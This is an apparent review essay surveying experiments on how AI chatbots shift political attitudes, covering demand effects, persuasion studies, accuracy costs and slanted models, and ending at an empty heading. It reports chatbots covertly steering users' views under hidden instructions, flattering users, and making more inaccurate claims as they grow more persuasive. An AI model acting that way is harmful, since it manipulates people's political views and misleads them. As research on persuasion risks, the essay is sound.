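A study might ask people to mark their view of abortion on a slider, have them spend ten minutes with a chatbot that defends legal abortion, and then show them the same slider again. They can easily guess what the researcher is looking for, and if they move the marker to be helpful, the result is a demand effect. A control group that talks about gardening doesn't remove this effect, because that group gets no such hint. Comparing a chatbot that argues for legal abortion with one that argues against it doesn't remove it either, since each would suggest a different "right" answer.

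Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested how much this matters by giving the game away. They repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 people, and told some of them, chosen at random, what the researchers expected to find. They then calculated

(effect among people who were told) − (effect among people who weren't)

If participants try to help researchers, telling them the hypothesis should increase the treatment effect. It didn't, although participants who were told were up to 22 percentage points more likely to pick the right hypothesis from a list later. In some versions, participants could also earn $0.25 for answers that supported the hypothesis. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where many people take surveys for income, this payment increased the effect in an experiment about war with democracies by 14 percentage points. It made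 no detectable difference in samples from the survey company Qualtrics.

These results answer the objection for typical survey experiments, but one reason to be careful about applying them to chatbots is that participants may have failed to help the researchers because they weren't reading. The blog post *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) discusses this explanation, and Mummolo and Peterson found that many people couldn't name the hypothesis minutes after reading it. A person who has spent ten minutes answering a chatbot's questions has paid attention and has heard its position repeatedly.

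The other reason is the size of the effects. Some people may have guessed the hypothesis without help, which would inflate the effect even in the group that wasn't told. Mummolo and Peterson checked for this by separating out participants who had guessed correctly in an earlier experiment. The effect among these people was 6 percentage points larger, a difference that could be due to chance. If it were real and entirely due to demand, it would add two to three percentage points to the overall effect, or 0.2 to 0.3 points on a 0-to-10 slider. Mummolo and Peterson consider that harmless except in studies of very small effects. But an AI system with a mild leaning might well have a very small effect, and the middle of that range, 0.25 points, would be half of the shift in the abortion example.

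De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, reached a compatible figure with a different method. They deliberately changed participants' beliefs about what the researcher wanted in 11 classic tasks, and used the responses to estimate limits on how far demand could move the results. The bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations. They call typical demand effects "probably modest". That is fair, but 0.13 is also the standardised size of a half-point shift on abortion. An effect of 0.4 standard deviations would be hard to attribute to demand.

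Experiments with chatbots suggest that people aren't simply reporting a shift to please the researcher. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,500 people received different disclosures about a chatbot that argued with them for a British policy. Telling people that the chatbot meant to persuade them reduced the shift. Orchinik and Rand also found that warnings reduced the shift, including the one that named the chatbot's side. People who wanted to please the researcher should have shifted further once they knew which side the chatbot was arguing for.

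However, a warning reveals the hypothesis and also gives people a reason to distrust the chatbot, which could outweigh a demand effect that is still there. It may also suggest that the researcher hopes they will resist, in which case part of the reduction is a demand effect in the other direction. A cleaner test would tell people only what the researchers expect to find, as Mummolo and Peterson did.

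Researchers can also make the conditions look alike. In the experiment in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), every participant talked with a chatbot that presented a party's view on a policy. The conditions differed in whether the chatbot spoke for the participant's own party and whether it agreed with the participant. The experiment measured polarization, so to give the expected answers, participants would have had to guess how their version of the chatbot should affect their feelings about the parties. According to the paper, this makes demand effects less likely but doesn't rule them out.

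### Hidden purposes, later surveys and real actions

People who don't know that anyone is trying to persuade them can't pretend to be persuaded. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers gave some participants a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever it could without arousing suspicion. The comparison group used an unmodified chatbot. Participants could still notice that both surveys asked about basic income, but the two groups had the same chance to notice.

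Eight weeks with the hidden chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36. The gap doesn't measure how much of the effect in ordinary persuasion studies comes from demand (participants giving the answers they think researchers want), because the topic seldom came up naturally and the hidden chatbot had few chances to argue. To isolate demand, an experiment would have to hold the amount of argument constant and vary only whether people recognised its purpose.

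A survey some weeks later helps because the conversation is no longer fresh and the urge to please has probably weakened. If the shift is still there, that urge becomes a less convincing explanation, although some people may remember their last answer and repeat it. If the shift has gone, people may have been persuaded and drifted back, or they may never have been persuaded, and the survey can't show which. When the main effects in the polarization experiment didn't persist, the researchers treated their immediate results as upper bounds on lasting change.

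Actions that take effort or money are harder to fake than slider answers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) measured donations of real money. A participant who only wants to be polite will probably think harder about giving money than about moving a slider. But signing a petition takes little effort, and someone who feels watched may sign for the same reason they would have moved the slider.

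Researchers can't use behaviour to check whether an attitude change was sincere. In the petition experiments, prompting the AI to focus on information about the issue produced relatively larger effects on attitudes, but not on actions. People who said they had learned more also showed larger attitude effects, again without a matching difference in signing. Someone can sign a petition because the AI made it feel urgent, without changing their opinion, or come to support a cause and never act on it. Researchers interested in both attitudes and behaviour have to measure both, and they need random assignment for signatures as much as for attitude ratings.

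## Does an AI told to persuade people change their views on policy?

When researchers instruct a chatbot to argue for a policy, people who talk with it usually become more favourable to that policy. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found this in three experiments with tens of thousands of UK adults, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Averaged over the chatbot versions they tested, one conversation raised agreement with its position by 9.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100, or about 0.9 points on a 0-to-10 slider. By comparison, the minute-long recordings of strangers in Belot and Briscese's experiment moved people by at most 0.35 points, counting only changes that people noticed.

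Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, exchanged messages with one of 19 language models, and rated the statement again. The control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers fixed the chatbot's side in advance, regardless of the participant's first answer, so regression to the mean can't explain the result. The experiments covered 707 issues, balanced between left and right, so the result doesn't depend on a few convenient topics.

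People who initially disagreed moved further, by 15.2 points on average, perhaps partly because they had more room to move. Everyone could leave after two exchanges without losing pay, but conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes. OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than when people read a 200-word message it had written.

### What makes one model more persuasive than another

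Larger models persuade better, but the gain is modest. Hackenburg and colleagues measured size by the amount of computation used in a model's initial training, and found that ten times as much computation made a model about 1.6 points more persuasive. Later training, called post-training, can matter more. The August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, yet the later one was 3.5 points more persuasive. OpenAI hasn't published what it changed.

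The researchers also tried two kinds of post-training aimed at persuasion. In one, they trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful conversations from the first experiment, which made no detectable difference. In the other, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would most change the listener's mind. This added 2.3 points for the open Llama models, which anyone can download and modify, but only 0.6 points for commercial models.

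When a second model picked its replies, the persuasive effect of a Llama model small enough for a laptop rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive chatbots. But the model that picked the replies was a version of GPT-4o, so the complete system would not have run on a laptop.

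Personalisation made the chatbots only slightly more persuasive, adding 0.4 points on average and no more than 1 with any method. Some chatbots received the participant's initial rating and reasons, and some also used details such as age, gender and party. The small effect is some reassurance for anyone who fears that a chatbot with personal data could work out how to sway each voter, although a short survey reveals much less about a person than months of private chats would.

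The chatbot's instructions mattered more. A chatbot simply asked to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, and one told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. The simple request also worked better than two techniques that researchers had developed for human persuaders: moral reframing, which means arguing from values the listener already holds, and deep canvassing, which relies on careful listening and personal experience.

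### Immigration

An average over hundreds of British issues can hide large differences between them, so it helps to look at immigration separately. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 argue with 1,862 Americans in May 2024. The researchers asked participants whether the government should spend more on border security, admit more immigrants, and make it easier for businesses to sponsor visas. These questions are closer to current disputes than the slider about whether legal immigrants help the country.

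GPT-4 always argued against the participant's initial view, while the control groups read or chatted about board games. Most versions shifted participants' views by 2.5% to 4% of the scale's length. A single generic message worked about as well as a message tailored to the reader or a six-turn conversation. A version that used motivational interviewing, in which the chatbot asks questions to help people find their own reasons to change, had no clear effect on immigration attitudes.

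The result on conversation may be consistent with the 41% advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues found. Over a three-point effect, that advantage is only about 1.2 points, and Argyle and colleagues estimate that their experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 points or more. They also found that people who moved towards their opponents on immigration didn't come to respect those opponents more.

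Two studies compare chatbots with the videos that campaigns use. For *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), Chen, Kalla and colleagues asked Americans whether "illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition", the lower fee that public colleges charge residents of their state. Some participants talked with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Others watched a three-minute video of a teacher whose undocumented students couldn't afford college, or a video on an unrelated subject. The chatbot and the teacher's video each raised the share who agreed by about 13 percentage points. It made no difference whether the chatbot called itself an AI or a human.

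A second experiment replaced the teacher with 30- to 60-second campaign adverts and added two topics, transgender people's use of restrooms and the federal minimum wage. The chatbot, now a newer version of Claude, again did no better than the videos.

Later models did better. In August 2025, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, repeated the tuition question with four models from different companies. Talking with one of them raised the share in favour by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a 43-second human video. Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest effect (22.4) and Grok 4 the smallest (18.8). On the minimum wage, the chatbots also had a larger effect than the advert (13.6 compared with 5.9), but the advert's figure is an adjusted estimate from the earlier study because a technical fault had replaced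 the advert with a blank page.

The improvement may come from changes in the conversations as well as from more capable models. The chatbots in the 2026 paper wrote a median of 614 words per conversation, against 258 to 281 in the 2025 paper. The earlier prompts also emphasized listening, compassion and rapport, which resembles the deep canvassing that did poorly in the British experiments. The comparison with video is affected by length too, because a conversation can last eight minutes and the video lasts 43 seconds. That comparison is still useful to a campaign choosing between a chatbot and a video, but it doesn't show that a chatbot is more persuasive per minute.

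In a further experiment in November 2025, Chen and colleagues had four models argue against each participant's view. On the tuition policy, the share in favour rose by 19 to 31 percentage points among people who had opposed it, but fell by only 5 to 9 points among those who had supported it.

Chen and colleagues report that the models were also more effective in the liberal direction on the minimum wage. This is true of the share of people who support the policy, but the result reverses for the average answer on the five-point scale. All four models moved supporters of a $15 minimum wage further against it (by 0.56 to 0.70 scale points) than they moved opponents towards it (by 0.32 to 0.52). The two measures can differ because someone who goes from "strongly agree" to "agree" has moved on the scale but still counts as a supporter. A general liberal advantage is therefore doubtful, although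 the advantage on tuition is large by either measure. The tuition advantage could come from better arguments or from a more open-minded audience, and the experiment can't separate the two because the side the chatbot argued depended on the participant's view.

### Candidates and a ballot measure

A conversation about policy can also change which candidate people prefer. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran experiments before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

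Preferences ran from 0 (entirely for one candidate) to 100 (entirely for the other). Talking with opposing chatbots left the two groups of participants 2.9 points further apart in the United States, 10.0 in Canada and 9.9 in Poland than they would otherwise have been. Each gap combines the effects of both chatbots, so if both were equally effective, each moved people by about half as much, or 1.4 points in the United States. Americans may have moved less because they already knew Donald Trump and Kamala Harris well, but the experiments didn't test this.

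The chatbots also changed how people said they would vote. In Canada, for example, people who talked with the chatbot supporting the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, were 9.8 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for him than people who talked with the one supporting his Liberal opponent, Mark Carney. People who talked with the pro-Carney chatbot were 8.4 points more likely to say they would vote for Carney than those who talked with the pro-Poilievre one. In all three countries, the chatbots arguing for the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had instructed every chatbot to be truthful.

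Lin and colleagues also tested persuasion on a policy, with about 500 Massachusetts residents who were about to vote on legalising some psychedelic drugs. Talking with a chatbot that argued for legalisation raised support among strong opponents by 14.8 points out of 100 relative to a control group. Among strong supporters, a chatbot that argued against it lowered support by 5.6 points. People with less extreme views were randomly assigned a chatbot arguing for or against, and the two groups ended up 22.7 points apart. The groups were small, with only 99 strong opponents, so the true effect on opponents could plausibly be from 6 to 24 points.

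Strong opponents also became 7.6 points more favourable to legalising drugs in general, but their views on cannabis didn't detectably change. They may have made up their minds about cannabis long before, since Massachusetts had already legalised it.

The same could be true of abortion and gun laws. The psychedelics result shows that people whose answers are near the end of a scale can change them, but most of those people probably haven't argued about psychedelics for as long as Americans have argued about abortion. Chen and colleagues asked about abortion and gun rights only before the conversations, as background, so their experiments can't show whether a chatbot would change those views. The average over 707 British issues can't show it either, so the effect on each topic would have to be measured separately.

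The table converts the published effects to points on a 0-to-100 scale. For a five-point scale, which has four steps from end to end, this means dividing the shift by four and multiplying by 100.

| Experiment | Topic | Shift, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Argyle and colleagues | US immigration policy, three questions | 2.5 to 4 |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | College costs for illegal immigrants, three questions | 9 |
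| Hackenburg and colleagues | 707 UK issues | 9 |
| Chen and colleagues, August 2025 experiment | College tuition for illegal immigrants, one question | 14 |
| Lin and colleagues | Legalising psychedelics, strong opponents only | 15 |

The low figure at the top comes from the oldest model and the broadest questions. A chatbot may win agreement more easily on a narrow proposal, because a person can accept that a student who grew up in Texas should pay the Texan fee without wanting the country to admit more immigrants. None of these experiments tested this by varying the breadth of the question while keeping the model the same.

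### Chatbots against expert humans

Comparing a chatbot with a person who can reply is a harder test of its persuasiveness than comparing it with a video. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and a partly different team had people in the UK discuss one of ten policies by text message with either a language model or a human. The participants didn't know which they were talking to. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about something unrelated to politics.

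The researchers sought out skilled human persuaders to compare with the AI. They ran a four-round tournament with 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten policies and got about eight hours of paid research time. The third group were professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. The best in each group could win up to £1,000.

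| Persuader | Shift, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | about 13 to 14 |

In the first two experiments, 275 people competed against unrestricted AI to persuade others on policy, and none had an estimated effect as large as the AI average. Among participants who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human, depending on which group the human persuader belonged to.

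These were typed conversations between strangers, and the researchers had disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text. A debater trained to speak quickly loses much of that skill when typing, and a canvasser can't use a friendly face or tone of voice. The results show that AI is more persuasive than people by text message, which campaigns use a great deal, but not whether it would also be more persuasive in person.

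### Why supplying more information seems to matter

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. The AI made an average of about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. This suggested that it might be winning because it supplied so much information, and the researchers tested that idea in two ways.

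The researchers first tried to make humans argue more like the AI. Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their own earlier conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only about 1 point, which could be chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. So the debaters had been limited by typing too slowly to carry out the AI's method, as well as by not knowing it.

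The researchers then limited the AI to the debaters' pace, with replies of about 50 words after a delay of about 92 seconds. Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it lost its advantage over the coached debaters. Participants continued the slower conversations for just as many turns, so boredom doesn't explain the drop. Their ratings of the strength of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned fell most. Their ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood fell about half as much.

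Other evidence supports this. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in these experiments, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. When Lin and colleagues forbade some chatbots to use facts and evidence, the gap between the two sides shrank from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. Removing personal details about the participant had no clear effect in Poland. In the 2025 British experiments, each extra claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion, although the correlation across the eight kinds of instruction could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.99.

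But there is also evidence that persuasion depends on more than the number of claims. The reported 54% increase implies that the debaters went from roughly three claims per conversation to between four and five, so they matched the slowed-down AI with fewer than half as many claims. Perhaps they chose better claims or offered something besides facts. The speed limit also changed the length and timing of replies, so it can't isolate the effect of the number of claims.

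Chen and colleagues raise a more direct objection. They copied the British experiments' instruction to use facts and evidence and found no overall gain in the share of people persuaded. In their November experiment, the instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. Conversations with more named sources and numbers weren't more persuasive either. They also suggest that forbidding facts, as Lin and colleagues did, may simply make a chatbot worse at conversation.

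This disagreement is smaller than it looks. On the full five-point scale, the instruction to use facts did as well as the plain one, or slightly better, in all four of Chen and colleagues' overall comparisons. A rating of how prominently a chatbot cites sources also doesn't measure how many factual claims it makes, since a chatbot can make thirty without naming a source. The large loss for GPT-5 is still evidence against a simple rule that more facts persuade better. There seems to be good evidence for the narrower claim that the volume of factual argument explains much of the AI's lead over humans in typed conversation.

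It is less clear why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little to the case, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one point that matters to a particular person, such as a policy's cost to their town. People might also take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing each item or learning much from the information.

### The cost in accuracy

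A chatbot that persuades by supplying more information might leave people better informed if that information were reliable. In the 2025 British experiments, an automated check that agreed closely with professional fact-checkers rated 81% of claims as more accurate than inaccurate. But the changes that made chatbots more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

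Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training. Such a chatbot would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5 points. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, of which six or seven (30%) would be inaccurate. The average conversation they studied contained roughly one inaccurate claim.

The inaccurate claims don't appear to be what persuades people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. David Rand, an author of both the British study and the election experiments, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." The inaccuracies more likely arise because a chatbot pressed for more and more supporting facts runs short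 of true ones.

People seem unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. In the contest with human experts, participants who received a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up. They felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Accuracy varied widely between models, and some were more accurate than the human persuaders. How well informed people are after such a conversation therefore depends mainly on the model and its instructions.

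### Real donations

In the final test of the contest with human experts, participants talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers about the charity Save the Children, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give away. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity from over 22,000 donors.

Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Most of the difference came from larger gifts, although the AI also persuaded more people to give. The AI was instructed to explain what a donation achieves in practice, so it again supplied information, but this time about the effect of the person's own action. That focus probably mattered, because in the petition experiments described earlier, general information about an issue changed attitudes more than it changed behaviour.

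Giving away part of an unexpected pound is a real decision but a very small one, so it provides little evidence about whether a chatbot could get someone to set up a monthly payment or change their vote.

### How much remains later, and who would have the conversation

Part of the change in attitudes lasts for some weeks. In the British experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after one month. On immigrants' college costs, 57% of the chatbot's effect remained after five weeks, and the effect of the teacher's video lasted equally well. The contest with human experts had the longest follow-up, in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. By then, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. When the researchers offered people another £1 after about four and a half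 months, the AI's advantage in donations had also disappeared.

All these participants had agreed to take a paid survey. In their 2025 study, Chen and colleagues advertised a political chatbot on Meta's social networks to see what it would cost to reach voters outside such surveys. Of 8,253 people who saw an offer of $1 for a conversation, 73 wrote at least two messages. The researchers estimated that a chatbot would cost less per persuaded voter ($48 to $74) than a video advert ($100).

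That ranking depends on an assumption that strongly favours the chatbot. In the estimate, the chatbot keeps its full experimental effect outside the experiment, but the advert keeps only 1% of its effect, the lowest figure any of 12 experts suggested. The experts' median figure was 14%, which would lower the advert's cost to about $7 per voter.

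## Does an AI with a political leaning change views without being told to persuade?

A chatbot can change people's attitudes even when nobody has told it to persuade them, and in one experiment it did so without being assigned a side. The size of the change differs a lot between experiments. The instructions also differ, with some researchers giving the model no political instructions and others making it voice an opinion in every reply.

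### A spoken conversation about feminism

In the feminism experiment, Frantzi and colleagues told every version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the other person was "interested in discussing whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough". They also told it to keep each reply under 125 tokens (roughly 90 words) and to try to keep the conversation going. One version received no other instructions. They told the second, "You support the position that feminism has not gone far enough," and gave the third the same sentence ending in "has gone too far". They also asked both of these versions to maintain the stance "if tenable".

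The model spoke first, in a voice set to sound cheerful, and conversations lasted ten minutes on average. A negative change on the slider is a move towards "not far enough", the feminist direction.

| Group | People | Average change | Effect compared with control (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded their own views (control) | 164 | −0.22 | |
| Model with no assigned stance | 164 | −0.54 | −0.37 (−0.66 to −0.09) |
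| Model supporting "not far enough" | 151 | −1.13 | −0.96 (−1.29 to −0.64) |
| Model supporting "too far" | 137 | +0.18 | +0.38 (0.14 to 0.62) |

The last column gives regression estimates for someone who started at 5, so its figures differ slightly from simple subtraction. The control group matters most for the "too far" result, because people who only recorded their views drifted 0.22 points in the feminist direction. More than half of the "too far" model's effect comes from its users not drifting the same way.

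The largest effect, 0.96 points, equals 9.6 points on a 100-point scale. Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar average effect, 9.4 points, when people in the UK talked with chatbots told to persuade them. The comparison is rough because their figure comes from typed conversations about hundreds of issues, but it suggests that asking a model to keep its stance can change people's views as much as asking it to persuade them.

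People who disagreed with the feminist position moved furthest. In the regression, the model assigned the "not far enough" stance moved someone who started at 8 by about 1.7 points and someone who started at 2 by about 0.2. The model with no assigned stance moved them by about 0.7 points and zero, respectively, but this second pattern became uncertain when the researchers used a method designed for scales with fixed ends.

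Dropout is a weakness of the study. About 29% of participants who passed the first attention check are missing from the analysis, many because they never opened the web application or had technical trouble. Dropout rates also varied somewhat between groups, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about 6% of the time.

### Why one stance moved people further

Frantzi and colleagues think GPT-4o argued better for the position it already leaned towards. They had another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, classify GPT-4o's behaviour in all 452 conversations, and checked a sample by hand. GPT-4o brought in new facts or examples in 98% of conversations when it supported "not far enough", compared with 88% when it supported "too far". In the "too far" conversations it also hedged more, and in 55% of them it changed the subject to avoid answering an argument, about twice as often as the other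 versions did. When someone disagreed, it addressed their reasons 83% of the time if it was defending the feminist position and about 25% of the time if it was defending the opposite one.

The attitude changes support this explanation less strongly than they seem to. Compared with the model given no stance, the instruction to support "not far enough" moved people a further 0.59 points in the feminist direction, and the instruction to support "too far" moved them 0.75 points the other way, so the two instructions were about equally powerful. The results look lopsided when compared with the control group because GPT-4o moved people 0.37 points in the feminist direction even without an assigned stance. An instruction to support "too far" also both adds arguments against feminism and removes some that the model would otherwise have made for it.

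The cause of the original 0.37 points is less clear. A leaning acquired in training is a plausible cause, but Frantzi and colleagues point out that there may be fewer widely accepted arguments for "too far." Some participants may also have been reluctant to sound hostile to feminism. The control group, who also spoke aloud, should have felt some of that reluctance, but they had no cheerful voice answering them. The experiment used one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired, so it can't show that a chatbot without instructions would also shift views on gun laws.

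### Did flattery do the work?

Chatbots often flatter users or soften disagreement to keep them comfortable, which researchers call sycophancy. Gemini detected it in 98% of conversations with the no-stance model and in about 87% of the others. After Frantzi and colleagues controlled for the model's stance and people's first answers, sycophancy did not predict people's final answers on the slider.

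That is weak evidence that flattery has no effect, because only about 40 of the 452 conversations lacked it. The true difference could be up to half a point in either direction, which is more than the effect of the no-stance model. The estimate also combines both stances. If flattery made each stance more persuasive, it would lower answers in one group and raise them in the other, and the two effects would partly cancel out.

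The direction of the shifts is a better reason to doubt that flattery explains them. The no-stance model moved the average attitude in one direction and seems to have moved critics of feminism the most, whereas a model that agreed with everyone would push supporters and critics apart.

People did rate a sycophantic model's arguments as closer to their own beliefs, by 2.7 points on a 0-to-10 scale, and as more persuasive, by 1.7 points. Across all the conversations, 63% of people said the model had supported their view. Ratings of persuasiveness didn't differ between the three versions, although the actual shifts did, so people's impressions are a poor guide to how much a chatbot has changed their views.

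### Chatbots with no political instructions

Most people who discuss politics with a chatbot use one that has no assigned stance on the issue. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested this situation with 4,088 Americans and six models from different companies, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. The whole system prompt was "Do not disclose your specific model name or company." Participants could edit or send a prewritten opening message, which asked the model to be their "discussion partner" while they explored their own views. Conversations averaged ten minutes.

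A quarter of participants were in the control group and chatted with the same models about travel. The system prompt restricted these chats to travel so that participants couldn't discuss the policies they had just rated.

The researchers grouped 65 proposals into 12 topics, and each person rated the proposals in one topic from 0 to 10. The proposals included a wealth tax on the richest Americans, a monthly payment of $1,000 to every adult, an end to emissions from coal by 2035, and photo identification for voters. More than half were about how chatbots should behave. The researchers left out immigration because the relevant information had changed since the last comparable poll, and they asked no questions about guns or abortion. Four items mention human rights, but they concern which organisations' perspectives a chatbot should draw on, not whether people support those rights.

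Individual answers changed by an average of 0.94 points on the US politics proposals and 1.30 points on the chatbot proposals. These are absolute changes, so ordinary inconsistency in people's answers could produce figures of this size. But people who discussed the policies changed their answers more than the travel group did, so the conversations had some effect.

Hewitt and colleagues chart the average signed change for each proposal but give no overall figure. A simple overall average would mean little, because a higher number indicates support for a wealth tax on one item and support for repealing the estate tax on another. They don't report recoding every item from left to right, which could have shown whether the chatbots moved people's views left or right overall.

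Hewitt and colleagues instead compared the signed changes with the results of four American deliberative polls from 2019 to 2023, each with between 393 and 962 participants. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the issues in small groups, questions competing experts, and answers the survey again. Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the chatbot conversations. Chance alone would produce a link this strong about 2% of the time for the political proposals and 1% for those on chatbots. The travel group showed no link.

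This is good evidence that chatbots without political instructions move average opinion in a consistent way. The researchers' further suggestion that this influence is broadly desirable is harder to accept. The match could arise because both processes give people information they didn't have. But it could also arise because the people who write briefing materials and the companies that train chatbots share a slant, in which case a slanted chatbot would score well. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that experts must choose what goes into the materials and that no such choice is free of bias.

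The chatbots also didn't bring Democrats and Republicans closer together, which is one of the best-known effects of deliberation. In the polls, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points. After the chatbot conversations it was 0.03 points wider, which is no detectable change. The standard deviation of answers fell by 0.13 points in the polls but rose by about 0.1 after the chatbot conversations, though chance could explain why it rose more than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that chatbots tell people what they want to hear more than human opponents do.

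The six models showed no reliable difference in how they changed attitudes, even though participants liked some much more than others. With roughly 40 people for each combination of model and topic, however, only a large difference would have shown up.

### Slanted answers about unfamiliar policies

A chatbot might have more influence when someone asks it to explain a policy they have barely heard of. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues had 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats use GPT-3.5 Turbo to learn about two obscure policies each. They added hidden text to every message a participant sent. In the conservative version, the text began "Respond as a radical right US Republican" and stated which side of the issue the model was on. The liberal version began "Respond as a radical left US Democrat", and the comparison version began "Respond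 as a neutral US citizen". In all three versions, the model had to be brief and avoid the first person. In the conservative and liberal versions, it also could not mention its party or ideology.

The policies that conservatives usually favour were covenant marriage, which is harder to leave than ordinary marriage, and a foreign policy in which the United States acts alone. Those that liberals usually favour were the Lacey Act of 1900, which penalises illegal trade in wildlife and plants, and zoning that allows apartment buildings.

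Participants mostly used the chatbot like a search engine. About 81% of their first messages asked what the policy was, and about 6% of participants asked for the model's opinion. The task therefore resembles ordinary use more than a debate would, though few real chatbots are as slanted as a "radical" one.

People in both parties who talked with the conservative version became less supportive of the liberal policies than people who used the neutral version, and their odds of a more conservative change were about four times as high. The liberal version reduced support for the conservative policies in both parties. The conservative version raised support for those policies among Democrats but had no clear effect on Republicans, perhaps because many of them already agreed.

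The liberal version had no detectable effect on support for the liberal policies, compared with the neutral one. The neutral version had already moved Democrats and Republicans in the liberal direction, which left little room for the liberal version to move them further. This could mean that GPT-3.5 leaned left even when told to be neutral, or that people who learn what the Lacey Act does tend to approve of it.

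Some of these changes came from people forming an opinion for the first time. Before the chat, participants could answer "I don't know enough to say", but afterwards they had to pick a side. That applied equally to every group, so it doesn't explain the differences between them. The results were also the same among people who said they had known nothing about the topic.

Fisher and colleagues also asked participants to imagine being a mayor dividing leftover money among public safety, veterans, schools and welfare. Participants proposed a split, got feedback from the chatbot, discussed it and then decided. The conservative chatbot's hidden text included the line "you want more funding for Public Safety and Veteran Services", and the liberal chatbot's included the same line about schools and welfare.

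Democrats who consulted the conservative version moved about 8 percentage points of the budget from schools and welfare to safety and veterans, and Republicans who consulted the liberal version moved about 8 points the other way. These figures are changes from participants' first answers to their last, but most of the shifts also differed clearly from those in the neutral group.

This task is closer to overt persuasion than the first, because the model was biased toward one outcome and its role was to give advice. Nearly half of participants asked it for feedback on their budget. Some may have followed the advice because the task seemed to call for it and because changing an imaginary budget had no real consequences.

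The slanted models didn't seem to use different persuasion techniques from the neutral one. When the researchers had GPT-4 classify the budget conversations, the clear differences were in the considerations each model raised. For example, the conservative model mentioned security more often, and the liberal model mentioned fairness more often. A model can therefore shift a decision through the considerations it raises, without a change in persuasion techniques.

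### Biden and Trump in 2024

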